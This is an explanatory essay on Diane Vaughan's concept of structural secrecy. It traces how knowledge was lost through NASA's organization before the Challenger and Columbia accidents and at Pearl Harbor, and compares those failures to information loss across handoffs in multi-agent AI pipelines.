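# Structural secrecy in organizations and the loss of knowledge in AI pipelines

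## What is structural secrecy, and what is an AI pipeline?

Structural secrecy is a term from the sociology of organizations. It means that an organization's ordinary structure (its departments, ranks, sites and reporting rules) keeps people from learning what others in the organization know or do, even though nobody is hiding anything. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea while studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. AI pipelines divide up work in a broadly similar way. One language model plans a task, others carry out parts of it, and their results pass through several more steps before a person sees an answer. It is an open question whether pipelines lose knowledge the way organizations do.

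### Vaughan's definition

Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), defines structural secrecy as the way the structure of organizations, and of their relations with regulators, "impedes knowledge and understanding of activities in the workplace". The definition includes regulators, so the people who fail to learn something may be outside the organization, such as a food inspector who sees only the records the factory sends.

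Vaughan distinguishes structural secrecy from individual secrecy, or a cover-up, in which people break rules on purpose to keep information from others. The commission that investigated the accident believed NASA's managers had broken the agency's rules. After studying those rules and the records of past decisions, Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed the rules and that routine features of the organization had hidden how serious the fault was. The distinction matters for preventing a repeat because punishment may deter people who know they are hiding something, but it does little about people who don't know there is anything to disclose. Vaughan cites earlier research on organizations where each employee's step was legitimate but the steps together amounted to a violation, and some of the people involved did not know it.

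An individual's silence is harder to separate from structural secrecy. In the clearest case of silence, someone has the relevant fact, sits in the right meeting and says nothing. Vaughan describes both problems in the telephone conference held the evening before the launch. Some participants kept quiet because they deferred to rank or thought their knowledge was out of date. Distance and a mute button kept people at two sites from learning that engineers at the third still objected. She attributes the silence to the agency's norms about who may speak, and the effect of the mute button to structural secrecy. The two overlap, however, because she also lists rank as a source of structural secrecy.

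Structural secrecy also differs from plain ignorance. If nobody in the organization has the fact, or the pieces from which someone could work it out, then no structure has concealed it. But the person who holds the information may not see it as a warning. The engineers who worked on the shuttle's boosters had come to regard the risk as acceptable. According to Vaughan, the structure kept outsiders, who might have judged differently, from seeing the pattern in the engineers' earlier decisions.

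### Where the secrecy comes from

Vaughan starts with an organization's size. As it grows, people in one part can no longer see most of what happens in another. She lists seven obstacles that then get in the way, and a large hospital can provide an everyday example of each.

- Division of labor: the pharmacy sees that one ward has doubled its orders for a sedative, and only the night nurses know why.
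- Hierarchy: a porter reports an elevator that keeps sticking, and three ranks up the director hears that maintenance is on schedule.
- Physical and social distance: staff at a clinic across town never see the crowded emergency room, and the cleaner who noticed something odd does not eat lunch with the surgeons.
- Specialist language: a radiologist writes that she "cannot exclude" a fracture, and an administrator takes this for good news.
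- Changing technology: a senior doctor who trained before the new monitors arrived cannot tell which alarms matter, and has no free week in which to learn.
- Rules that produce more paper than anyone reads: every department head must receive every incident form, so each gets two hundred a week and reads ten.
- Executive summaries: a forty-page infection report shrinks to one page with a steady average, and the ward where infections tripled drops out.

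Vaughan notes the irony that the paperwork and summaries that contribute to structural secrecy are attempts to spread information. NASA had also built a review procedure to bring the parts of the organization together before each launch, with reviewers whose job was to challenge the engineers' analyses. Structural secrecy persisted because the reviewers could challenge only what the engineers presented to them.

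A better manager would not remove these seven sources, since a hospital, for example, could not run without departments or summaries. Vaughan calls these conditions common to all organizations, so they cannot by themselves explain why one organization fails and another does not. In her account of Challenger, structural secrecy is one of three causes that worked together. The article does not estimate how much each of the seven sources contributes.

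### One request through a pipeline

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to respond to text with text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) defines an agent as software that uses such a model to plan and carry out self-directed actions toward goals that people set. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists tools, ways of exchanging messages, and memory as the usual additions to the model. An agent needs memory because a model can take in only so much text at once. Engineers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

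Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a working pipeline in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). Its models date from the first half of 2025, but its layout is common and useful for tracing a request. Suppose a school's business manager asks such a system which of three portable heaters to buy for the classrooms, and mentions that the building has old wiring.

Her message goes to the orchestrator, the agent that divides the task and later assembles the results (handoff 1). The orchestrator makes a plan and saves it to memory (handoff 2). Anthropic included this step because the system cut off text beyond 200,000 tokens, and the plan could otherwise have been lost.

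Next the orchestrator writes a brief for each of several subagents, say one on prices, one on running costs and one on safety (handoff 3). From here on, the brief replaces the manager's own words. If the safety brief omits the old wiring, the safety subagent has no reason to look into it. Anthropic's early briefs often lacked enough detail. When told to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 automotive chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

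The safety subagent sends a query (handoff 4) to a retriever, the component that fetches documents, and gets passages back (handoff 5). In the simplest design, the retriever returns the stored passages that most resemble the query, so it might miss a recall notice that lists the heater only by part number. Anthropic's subagents instead searched the web repeatedly and adjusted their queries as they went, but the ranking of search results still partly determined which sources they used. Human testers noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms optimized for search engines over better sources, such as academic papers, that ranked lower.

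Each subagent then condenses its findings and reports to the orchestrator (handoff 6). According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, an outside summary of the company's guidance, a subagent may go through tens of thousands of tokens and typically returns 1,000 to 2,000. A subagent that goes through 30,000 tokens and returns 1,500 passes on 5% as much text as it processed. The subagents in Anthropic's system could not coordinate while they worked, and the orchestrator could not redirect them. If the price subagent came across the recall, it could pass that information on only by giving it space in a report about prices.

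The orchestrator combines the reports, rereading its plan from memory if its working text has grown too long (handoff 7). It may send out more subagents. Then a checker receives the draft (handoff 8). In Anthropic's system, this was a citation agent that matched the claims in the draft to places in the source documents. This kind of check covers only what the draft contains, so it would miss a recall that never reached the draft. Finally, the answer goes to the manager (handoff 9).

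Anthropic says such a multi-agent system suits only tasks valuable enough to pay for it, since it used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On the company's internal research test, a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent. Nobody outside the company has the test, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Anthropic attributes the gain to the fact that several context windows can take in more material than one. Its engineers describe search as compression and the subagents as "intelligent filters". So the condensing at handoff 6 is a large part of why the pipeline exists, much as a hospital director wants a one-page summary because she cannot read forty pages.

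### The comparison, as a hypothesis

Most of Vaughan's sources of structural secrecy have some counterpart in this route. A similar layout doesn't prove anything about what gets lost, so the table lists each similarity with an observation that would support it.

| Source in Vaughan's list | Similar feature of a pipeline | What to expect if the likeness is real |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labor | Each subagent works from its own brief and its own context window | Facts held by different subagents stay uncombined, though one model with all of them would combine them |
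| Hierarchy | Findings go up to an orchestrator, which writes the answer | Warnings become rarer or milder at each level |
| Physical and social distance | Subagents have no channel to one another during the work | Subagents duplicate work or act at cross purposes |
| Specialist language | A retriever selects by likeness to the query | Relevant passages in unfamiliar wording stay behind |
| Changing technology | Agents meet new tools with uneven descriptions | Agents misuse new tools or misread their output |
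| Rules that produce more paper | Agents send one another frequent updates | More messages lead to less use of the important ones |
| Executive summaries | Subagents condense their reports | Losses grow as reports get shorter |

Practitioners have already seen hints of some of this. Anthropic reports that its early agents distracted each other with excessive updates, and that agents encounter unfamiliar tools whose descriptions vary wildly in quality. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, a programmer's account of a session with four subagents, describes two of them separately working out the same code before either could begin. Another ran a command that temporarily sets aside every unsaved change in a shared folder while the others were writing there, though nothing broke. These anecdotes show friction between agents more than lost knowledge.

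AI pipelines seem to resemble organizations most in their summaries and division of labor, and least in social distance, which has no obvious counterpart in a pipeline. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) even disputes that an agent's role resembles a position on an organizational chart.

The part of Vaughan's definition about regulators also applies, with the user in the regulator's place. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, note that the user of such a system has only a partial or indirect view of what the individual agents do. At first, Anthropic's own engineers could not see much more. When users complained that agents were missing obvious information, the engineers could not tell why until they began to record every step of the system's work.

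Some barriers in a pipeline are deliberate. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system with two checkers. The Corroborator compares each draft with the sources, while the Critic judges the argument without access to the sources, so that familiarity with them cannot bias its judgment. The Corroborator classified 52 percent of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. Waites presents this as an observation from a working system, not a controlled experiment, but the design suggests that not every restriction on information should be treated as a loss.

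A wrong answer from a pipeline is weak evidence of structural secrecy, because the model may be unable to draw the right conclusion from the evidence. Researchers have to rule this out, as they do when studying an organization. They can use a full-information control, in which they give one model all the evidence that was spread across the components and ask it the same question. If that model answers correctly and the pipeline does not, the error probably came from how the pipeline divided and passed on the evidence.

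### How far scholars have applied the term

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) come nearest to applying structural secrecy to AI pipelines, but they apply it to the laboratories that build AI and do not extend it to the systems those laboratories build. Safety teams, product teams and leadership in these laboratories have different incentives and information, so a safety researcher's concern may never influence the decision to release a model. They also concede that their evidence, which includes the public resignations of safety researchers, fits organizations learning under difficult conditions as well as organizations drifting toward failure.

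A handful of web and preprint searches found no scholarly use of "structural secrecy" for AI pipelines, though they may have missed one in a neighboring field. Researchers who design pipelines borrow from organization theory, mostly from the branch concerned with how to arrange work. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) assembles agent teams using Meredith Belbin's nine team roles and Henry Mintzberg's five mechanisms of coordination. *OrgAgent* (2026) also draws on Mintzberg and organizes agents like a company. Reid and colleagues use the plainer term "information loss" and count it among the communication failures that can derail a group of agents. Vaughan's term would add the claim that such losses can come from the structure working as intended, with no component at fault.

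Informal writers have come closer to the comparison. *The Hidden Killer in Multi-Agent Systems*, a personal blog post by chunhualiao, says that an agent acts like a layer of middle management when it rewrites a user's information before delegating, and that it gives no sign of having left anything out. *Structural Secrecy*, an unsigned article on the Orange Pill Wiki, does apply Vaughan's term to AI tools, but uses it to mean the difficulty of inspecting the reasoning inside a single model rather than the loss of information between components.

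Writers on AI more often borrow another of Vaughan's ideas, the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually redefine a warning sign as acceptable because earlier instances did no harm. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) shares an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies the idea to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system will read. Structural secrecy concerns who gets to see a warning sign, rather than how people who have seen it come to judge it. According to Vaughan, structural secrecy helped the redefinition last at NASA because people outside the booster group could not see the pattern well enough to step in.

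## What did NASA's engineers know before Challenger and Columbia were lost?

Before each accident, NASA's engineers knew that part of the space shuttle was behaving in a way its designers had not intended. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the boosters on several flights before Challenger broke up in 1986. Foam insulation had been striking the shuttles since their first flight in 1981, and a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. Most of the engineers who worried about these faults did not expect to lose the shuttle. They doubted that the evidence for its safety was good enough, but the people who could have acted on those doubts heard a weaker version of them or none at all.

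### Years of damaged seals

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. At each joint between segments, two rubber rings called O-rings kept the burning gas inside, with the second ring serving as a backup. On January 28, 1986, gas escaped through a joint in Challenger's right booster, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

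Engineers had seen problems in the booster joint long before Challenger was lost. In a 1977 test, the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed more tightly. After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, they found that hot gas had eroded one of the O-rings that sealed the joint.

Vaughan reconstructed what the booster work group (the engineers and managers assigned to the boosters) did after each such discovery. They first treated the damage as an increased risk. Then they analyzed it, found a cause peculiar to that flight, fixed it, and used tests and calculations to satisfy themselves that the booster could tolerate that much damage. The official label became "Acceptable Risk", and they recommended flying. When damage appeared again, they measured it against what they had already accepted. Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance.

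She argues that each step looked reasonable at the time. Most flights came back with no booster damage. The engineers expected a reusable craft of a new design to need repairs, and the damage grew gradually. If it had appeared on every flight from one common cause, she thinks the signal would have been strong enough to shake the group's belief. But in July 1985 one member of the group, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, warned his company's vice president of engineering in a memo that the fault could kill people.

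Before every launch, the work group took its assessment to the Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings at higher and higher levels of NASA. The reviewers were aggressive, but the shuttle had some 60 million parts, and they received far more paper than they could absorb. They therefore depended on oral briefings from the people who had done the work. They could find a weak calculation in a briefing, but were much less likely to find a mistaken assumption underlying it. A House committee that investigated the accident concluded that nobody could expect these reviews to stop a flight over a design flaw the project had already judged acceptable.

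The history of the seals reached NASA headquarters at least once, in an August 1985 briefing, but flights continued. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, judged in its 1986 report that the briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. The briefing counts against any explanation in which people outside the work group never saw the pattern.

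Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, reported in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986) that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. It lost two in its first 113 missions, including Columbia. Two losses are too few for a precise estimate, but they fit the engineers' figure much better.

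Feynman suggested that managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect its funding, or may have sincerely believed their number because they communicated so poorly with their own engineers. Only the second explanation would be structural secrecy. He also objected to the reasoning behind the launches. In a passage that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reprints, he points out that the O-rings were not designed to erode, so erosion was a clue that something was wrong, and a safe return did not make the erosion evidence of safety.

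### The evening before the launch

Challenger had passed its readiness review two weeks before the launch date. On January 27 a forecast of unusual cold reopened the question of whether to launch. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber rings would spring back too slowly to seal a joint as it opened. Thiokol had tested this and reported the results to Marshall the previous August. At 100°F a compressed ring stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

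The engineers also had evidence from the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, when the seals were at about 53°F and soot blew past a primary ring. They therefore recommended against launching with the seals colder than 53°F. They expected temperatures below 30°F the next morning.

Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the recommendation not to launch by telephone. According to Vaughan, the Utah engineers had hurried to finish before midnight, when expensive preparations would begin at the launch site. They divided the charts among themselves and faxed them without checking them together, and NASA's managers found errors that contradicted the engineers' argument. The evidence also included a flight at 75°F on which gas had got past a seal, which complicated the argument that cold was the danger. The Marshall managers challenged the engineers more harshly than usual.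 One said he was appalled by the recommendation, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch.

Thiokol then asked to leave the call for a few minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson made their case again to their own managers. A senior manager told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers in charge agreed to recommend launching and rejoined the call to announce it.

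By morning, then, what people knew depended on where they stood:

- Thiokol's managers in Utah had heard the whole objection, twice, from the engineers who made it.
- Marshall's managers knew that Thiokol had first recommended a delay. Because of the muted line, they did not know that the engineers in Utah still objected. Those in Florida did hear from Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative there, who went on arguing against the launch after the company had reversed itself.
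- Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program from Houston, and Jesse Moore, the headquarters official with the final say, had heard nothing about the 53°F recommendation or the argument over it.

Vaughan found that the engineers in Utah, in turn, did not know that people at the other two sites had been expecting someone to stop the launch.

### Did the managers break the rules?

The Rogers Commission blamed Marshall's managers for much of this. It found that the officials who approved the launch did not know about the recent history of the seals, the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they would very probably have delayed the launch if they had known. The commission also thought that managers at Marshall tended to keep serious problems inside their center and try to solve them there.

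Vaughan found that the managers had followed the rules, and she calls the disaster a mistake rather than misconduct. If she is right, the rules allowed a contractor's objection to go no higher than the managers who considered it settled. An honest manager could follow the rules and still not tell Aldrich and Moore about the objection.

She accepts that schedule and cost mattered. The shuttle program had won its funding by promising frequent, economical flights. But in her account, this pressure affected both engineers and managers before anyone consciously weighed safety against the schedule. For example, the engineers set their own midnight deadline.

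In Boisjoly's much simpler account, he and his colleagues gave a clear warning and managers overruled it. He told the commission that engineers usually had to show that it was safe to launch, but at this meeting they had to show beyond doubt that it was not.

Vaughan and Boisjoly disagree partly about how clear the warning was. Vaughan reports that all but one of the contractor's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage to the seals, but not a catastrophe. People also tend to remember warnings as clearer in hindsight, though that cannot explain Boisjoly's memo, which he wrote six months before the accident. His description seems right for the Thiokol managers, who heard the engineers in person and overruled them. Structural secrecy explains little about that decision. It explains more about Marshall, where people were far away and could not hear over a muted line that the engineers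 still objected, and about Aldrich and Moore. Vaughan and the commission agree about what Aldrich and Moore did not know, but disagree about whether anyone had a duty to tell them.

### The chart nobody drew

Vaughan thinks the engineers had the data to convince NASA, although several of them said after the Challenger accident that they had lacked it. Two members of the commission's staff, neither of them an engineer, later compared temperature with seal damage for every earlier launch. They found damage on all four flights with joints at 65°F or colder, but on only three of the twenty warmer flights.

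The comparison must include the warm flights without damage. Someone who looks only at the damaged flights sees one at 53°F, another at 75°F and several in between, and may well conclude that temperature didn't affect the damage.

Before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers faxed thirteen charts to NASA, none of which plotted O-ring damage against temperature for all the flights. Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, centered his criticism on this omission in *Visual Explanations* (1997). He argued that the engineers had reached the right conclusion but presented it too badly to persuade, and that one proper graph would have made the danger obvious.

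Wade Robison, Roger Boisjoly and colleagues replied to Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), pointing out that the engineers did not have the seal temperatures for all the earlier flights and so could not have drawn his graph that evening. They also criticized the graph for mixing air temperatures with seal temperatures and for combining different kinds of damage into one score, although the engineers' argument was about gas blowing past the rings.

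If the reply is right about the missing temperatures, the failure looks more like structural secrecy than it does in Tufte's version. The information existed, since the commission's staff put the figures together within months, but the people who needed it did not have it in one place. Even with the complete graph, the engineers would have had to predict what would happen at more than 20 degrees below the temperature of any previous launch. Vaughan argues that in such conditions NASA should have accepted the informed intuition of the people closest to the hardware as a reason to wait, although it would have been right to reject intuition as a reason to fly.

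### Columbia and the falling foam

Columbia took off on January 16, 2003. After 81.7 seconds, a large piece of foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. Superheated gas entered through the damage when the shuttle returned on February 1, and the seven astronauts died. Panels of reinforced carbon-carbon protected the wing's front edge, while tiles protected most of its underside, and this difference became important during the flight.

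NASA originally required that the tank shed no debris. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris caused so much damage that workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. During the Challenger investigation, Arnold Aldrich had cited the handling of foam damage as an example of how well the program managed risk.

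The piece of foam that hit Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a foam wedge near one of the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle. This ramp had shed foam on at least six earlier flights, although nobody noticed two of those losses until the board asked for the images to be reviewed again. Counting Columbia's last flight, the ramp shed foam on about one in ten of the flights with images good enough to check.

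NASA's response to each foam loss depended on how the agency classified it. If the loss was an "In-Flight Anomaly", some part of the agency had to solve the problem, or show it was harmless, before the next launch. Managers closed the 1983 anomaly because workers had repaired the tiles, but recorded no correction to the foam. After another loss in 1992, one office closed its file by calling the damage an accepted risk, and another by deciding that foam loss was not a safety issue. Managers later used the two phrases interchangeably, although an accepted risk is a known danger that the agency tolerates and "not a safety issue" means there is no danger.

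In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, foam from the same ramp hit one of the boosters. The photo analysts recommended calling it an anomaly. Managers declined, for the first time after a known loss of foam from the ramp, and instead told the fuel tank project to find the cause. The deadline for its answer slipped until after Columbia was due back. The decision also kept the strike out of NASA's problem database, which included only the foam strikes that managers had declared anomalies. An engineer searching the database for a trend would therefore have missed some of the strikes.

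At the next Flight Readiness Review, the fuel tank project's manager used two slides to argue that the tank was safe to fly. He cited 112 flights without serious damage, the workers' experience and an unchanged design, although the design had changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp would not shed foam on the next flight, but its calculation left out three known cases of foam loss. The reviewers accepted the case for flying. Some insisted on replacing a claim that foam had never been a safety issue with the words "accepted risk", and the agency's safety chief asked for a new hazard assessment, but neither step delayed a launch.

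Linda Ham attended that review and later chaired the team that managed Columbia's flight. Five days after Columbia's launch, she reread the argument and told her boss by email that it "was lousy then and still is". The board thinks she was by then worried about the next mission, which NASA might have had to postpone if the argument failed. That could also have delayed a space station deadline, which was so prominent that headquarters had sent managers a screen saver counting down to it.

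### Three requests for pictures

The photo analysts spotted the strike on the second day of the flight. One of the cameras that might have shown the damage lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The analysts sent their video clip to hundreds of people at NASA and its contractors, so the strike was no secret. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida, to find out whether the military could photograph the wing in orbit.

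Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to study the strike. Under NASA's procedures it should have become an official "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a direct tie to the shuttle's managers. Nobody gave it that status, so it worked without their direction. On the sixth day its members decided they needed pictures too. Bob White, a contractor manager who had heard their concerns, telephoned Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager in Houston. Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair from NASA, emailed a manager in his own engineering department. That was not the normal route during a flight, so the shuttle's managers took his request as something engineers would like to have, with no bearing on the mission.

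Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department. When Ham found out, she asked four colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. They all said no, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew its request on the morning of the seventh day, within 90 minutes of making it.

The team heard that the answer was no and assumed that managers had considered their request and turned it down. In fact, the refusal was partly a response to what Page and Hale had started in Florida. A contractor manager had said the engineers must show a "mandatory need" for pictures, so they began to discuss whether they could. When investigators later asked what the phrase meant, most of the engineers shrugged.

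Ham and other managers also lacked information. They doubted that pictures would show enough detail. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance needed to know what the military's cameras could do, and nobody tried to find out how good the pictures might be. Classification, which is deliberate secrecy, added to the structural secrecy.

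Besides the three requests, the board counted eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

| Day of flight | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Rocha asked by email whether the crew would inspect the wing | He received no answer |
| 6 | Austin told a meeting that the crew had filmed the tank as it separated | Nobody asked the astronaut for the rest of his film |
| 6 | Headquarters staff discussed pictures with a government imaging agency | Nobody took it further |
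| 7 | Hale asked a military representative to start planning for pictures | Ham had the work stopped |
| 7 | Mike Card, a safety manager at headquarters, spoke to a safety official in Houston | The official had heard that the strike was within past experience, and did nothing |
| 7 | Card spoke to Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest safety official | O'Connor left the matter to the shuttle's managers |
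| 8 | Barbara Conte, from mission operations, took Rocha's concern to a flight director | He checked with a colleague and replied that the program had said no |
| 14 | Card discussed an offer of military help with the head of human spaceflight | The head accepted it only at low priority, and nobody took pictures |

The concern about pictures reached people in several parts of the agency, including some near the top. They deferred to the shuttle's managers, who had made up their minds before receiving the team's analysis. Those managers relied on Calvin Schomburg, a trusted tile expert who often advised them and who told them any damage from the strike could be repaired after landing. He was not an expert on the carbon panels at the front of the wing, and nobody asked how far his expertise went.

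### From the engineers' analysis to the minutes

The engineers' early estimates of the foam's size and speed were very accurate. They predicted the damage with Crater, a mathematical model that Boeing had tested against pieces of debris no larger than 3 cubic inches. The board estimated that the foam that hit Columbia was 400 times that size. The engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it for this strike. The more experienced Boeing group in California, which had just handed over responsibility for the model, did not help interpret the results.

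The Crater model predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage and ignored a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. A similar tool, based on tests with ice, suggested that debris would penetrate the carbon panels if it hit them at more than 15 degrees. One of the team's fifteen scenarios had foam hitting these panels, the part of the wing that actually failed, at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that foam, being lighter than ice, would not break through. Some were uncomfortable with that judgment, but the team did no further analysis of the panels.

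On January 24, the ninth day, the team presented its results to Don McCormack, who ran the engineering support room for the mission. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. The team had cut a slide saying it wanted pictures. It stressed the uncertainties but concluded that its analysis showed no threat to the safety of the flight.

In the title of one slide, the engineers wrote that test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the model erred on the side of caution. Tufte, who studied the slide for the board, found that it divided eleven simple sentences among six levels of headings and bullets. In the last line, the engineers compared the volume of the foam ramp, 1,920 cubic inches, with the 3 cubic inches used in the tests. By their own figures at the time, they were using the model on something 640 times as large as the foam used in the tests. Tufte suggested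 that the title should have called the models irrelevant. He also noticed that the engineers used "significant" or "significantly" five times, for anything from a detectable effect to damage that would kill the crew.

An hour later McCormack summarized the analysis for Ham's team, without the slides. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris and where it had hit, but no sign of a burn-through. Ham asked whether that meant there would be no catastrophic damage, only tiles to replace, and McCormack agreed. Schomburg then gave his opinion, but people listening by telephone complained that they could not hear him. Ham told them that Schomburg did not believe there would be a burn-through, and asked for questions. The official minutes did not mention the foam.

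The engineers' doubt was reported less fully at each step. They had explained it aloud to McCormack and put part of it at the bottom of a slide. He gave it one sentence, Ham left it out when she restated his conclusion, and the minutes did not show that there had been a discussion. McCormack reported the team's conclusion correctly but left out most of what made it unreliable. Two days later, Rocha complained that Ham had probably gone away thinking the analysis was complete, when one serious case was still open. McCormack corrected that impression at the next meeting, by which time the engineers had finished the last case and again found no threat to the flight.

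### Having to prove the danger

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had required the engineers to prove the situation was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. The engineers needed pictures to tell how bad the damage was, but managers would not seek pictures until the engineers could show that the damage was bad.

Some of the silence came from individual engineers who did not press the point. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. He might have argued differently, though, if he had known that the refusal was not a final answer to his own request. Other engineers told investigators that people who raised safety doubts risked ridicule.

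Bad news also spread less widely than good news. Robert Daugherty, a landing gear specialist at NASA's Langley center in Virginia, arranged simulations of a landing with two flat tires, which he thought heat damage might cause. He sent the favorable results to many people in Houston, including the Debris Assessment Team. He sent the most unfavorable results only to his own managers and a few engineers. A flight director told Columbia's commander and pilot about the strike mainly so that a reporter's question would not surprise them, and assured them that it was no cause for concern.

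The managers knew that foam could destroy a shuttle. On the seventh day Ham asked whether she could say that foam was too light ever to endanger one. Austin wrote back "NO" and named the carbon panels among the critical areas. Even Schomburg wrote that a hit from a large enough piece could lead to a hole burning through the skin, though he expected only a few gouged tiles this time. But the managers did not ask how strong the evidence was that this piece had done no harm.

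Ham also believed that little could be done about serious damage. After the accident, the board asked NASA to test that belief. NASA's study found that workers could have prepared another shuttle, Atlantis, for launch by February 10, and that Columbia's crew could have kept their air breathable until February 15. A rescue would have required astronauts to confirm the damage by the fifth day of the flight and NASA to expose a second crew to the same risk from foam. Success was far from certain, but nobody examined the possibility during the flight.

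### What the two accidents have in common

Before both accidents, NASA came to accept a fault in small steps, and each safe return made the next flight easier to approve. Engineers had to prove a danger that they could only suspect. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, notes that investigators in both cases asked why NASA kept flying with damage it knew about, and why managers accepted the risk on the last flight despite their engineers' concerns. She had ended her book on Challenger by predicting another accident, because she saw that the same organizational causes were still present.

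Vaughan testified to the Columbia investigation board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report, so the board's use of her idea of normalized deviance is not fully independent support for her theory. The emails, logs and transcripts from the flight are better evidence, because the people writing and speaking were not trying to illustrate a theory.

The two accidents differ in what the engineers said and in what information was missing. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching Challenger, and their managers reversed the recommendation in a single evening. Columbia's engineers had more than a week and wanted a better look at the possible damage, but they never formally declared the shuttle unsafe, and they agreed in the end that their analysis showed no threat to the flight. Before Challenger, nobody had put together the pattern in the records of earlier flights. During Columbia's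 flight, nobody yet knew the decisive fact, that the wing had a hole, and managers turned down the chance to look for it.

Structural secrecy fits the muted telephone line, the foam strikes missing from the database and the engineers who mistook a reply to someone else for a reply to them, but not the Thiokol managers who heard the objection in person or Ham's failure to ask the team that was studying the strike. Vaughan's finding that Challenger's managers had followed the rules does not apply to Columbia. Under NASA's rules, Ham's team was supposed to meet every day of the flight, but it met five times in sixteen days.

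## Did intelligence agencies fail in the same way?

Intelligence agencies divide their work much as NASA did. Some people collect evidence, others interpret it, and leaders read a short version. But the agencies study opponents who try to mislead them, and they deliberately keep secrets from one another. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, useful evidence got lost among evidence that pointed elsewhere. Before September 11, 2001, several offices each held part of the evidence, and nobody combined it. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, doubts about the evidence were gradually lost as reports moved up to leaders. Structural secrecy explains much of the September 11 failure, some of the Iraq failure and little of the Pearl Harbor failure.

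### Pearl Harbor and the noise

American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes before Japan attacked the fleet in Hawaii, so it was hard to understand why the attack came as a surprise. Some people blamed negligent commanders, and others suspected a plot by the president. In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) offered an explanation that didn't depend on negligence or a plot.

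Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the evidence that points to a coming event, from noise, the incomplete and conflicting material around it. According to the History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, some intelligence pointed to Pearl Harbor, but other reports suggested that Japan might attack Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had left people less alert. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

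A competent officer can see a real signal and do nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a surprise attack comes in one week out of 500. Unusual radio traffic precedes 90 percent of attacks, but it also occurs in 5 percent of ordinary weeks. Over 500 weeks, the officer will notice it about 25 times when no attack is coming and at most once before an attack. Each time the officer notices it, the chance of an attack is only about 3.5 percent.

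A second sign, just as informative and independent of the first, would raise the chance to about 39 percent. An officer who sees both signs has a strong reason to raise the alarm, but if two officers each see only one, neither has that reason unless they talk to each other. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a later mathematical treatment of Pearl Harbor, the decision to warn also depends on whether the signals are independent and how fast the crisis is moving.

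In Wohlstetter's account, intelligence agencies failed because they had too much material. This problem overlaps with structural secrecy when an organization produces more paper than its members can read, as NASA did before its launches. But much of the noise at Pearl Harbor would have confused even a single reader with unlimited time, because the evidence pointed in several directions.

### Two hijackers and a flight student

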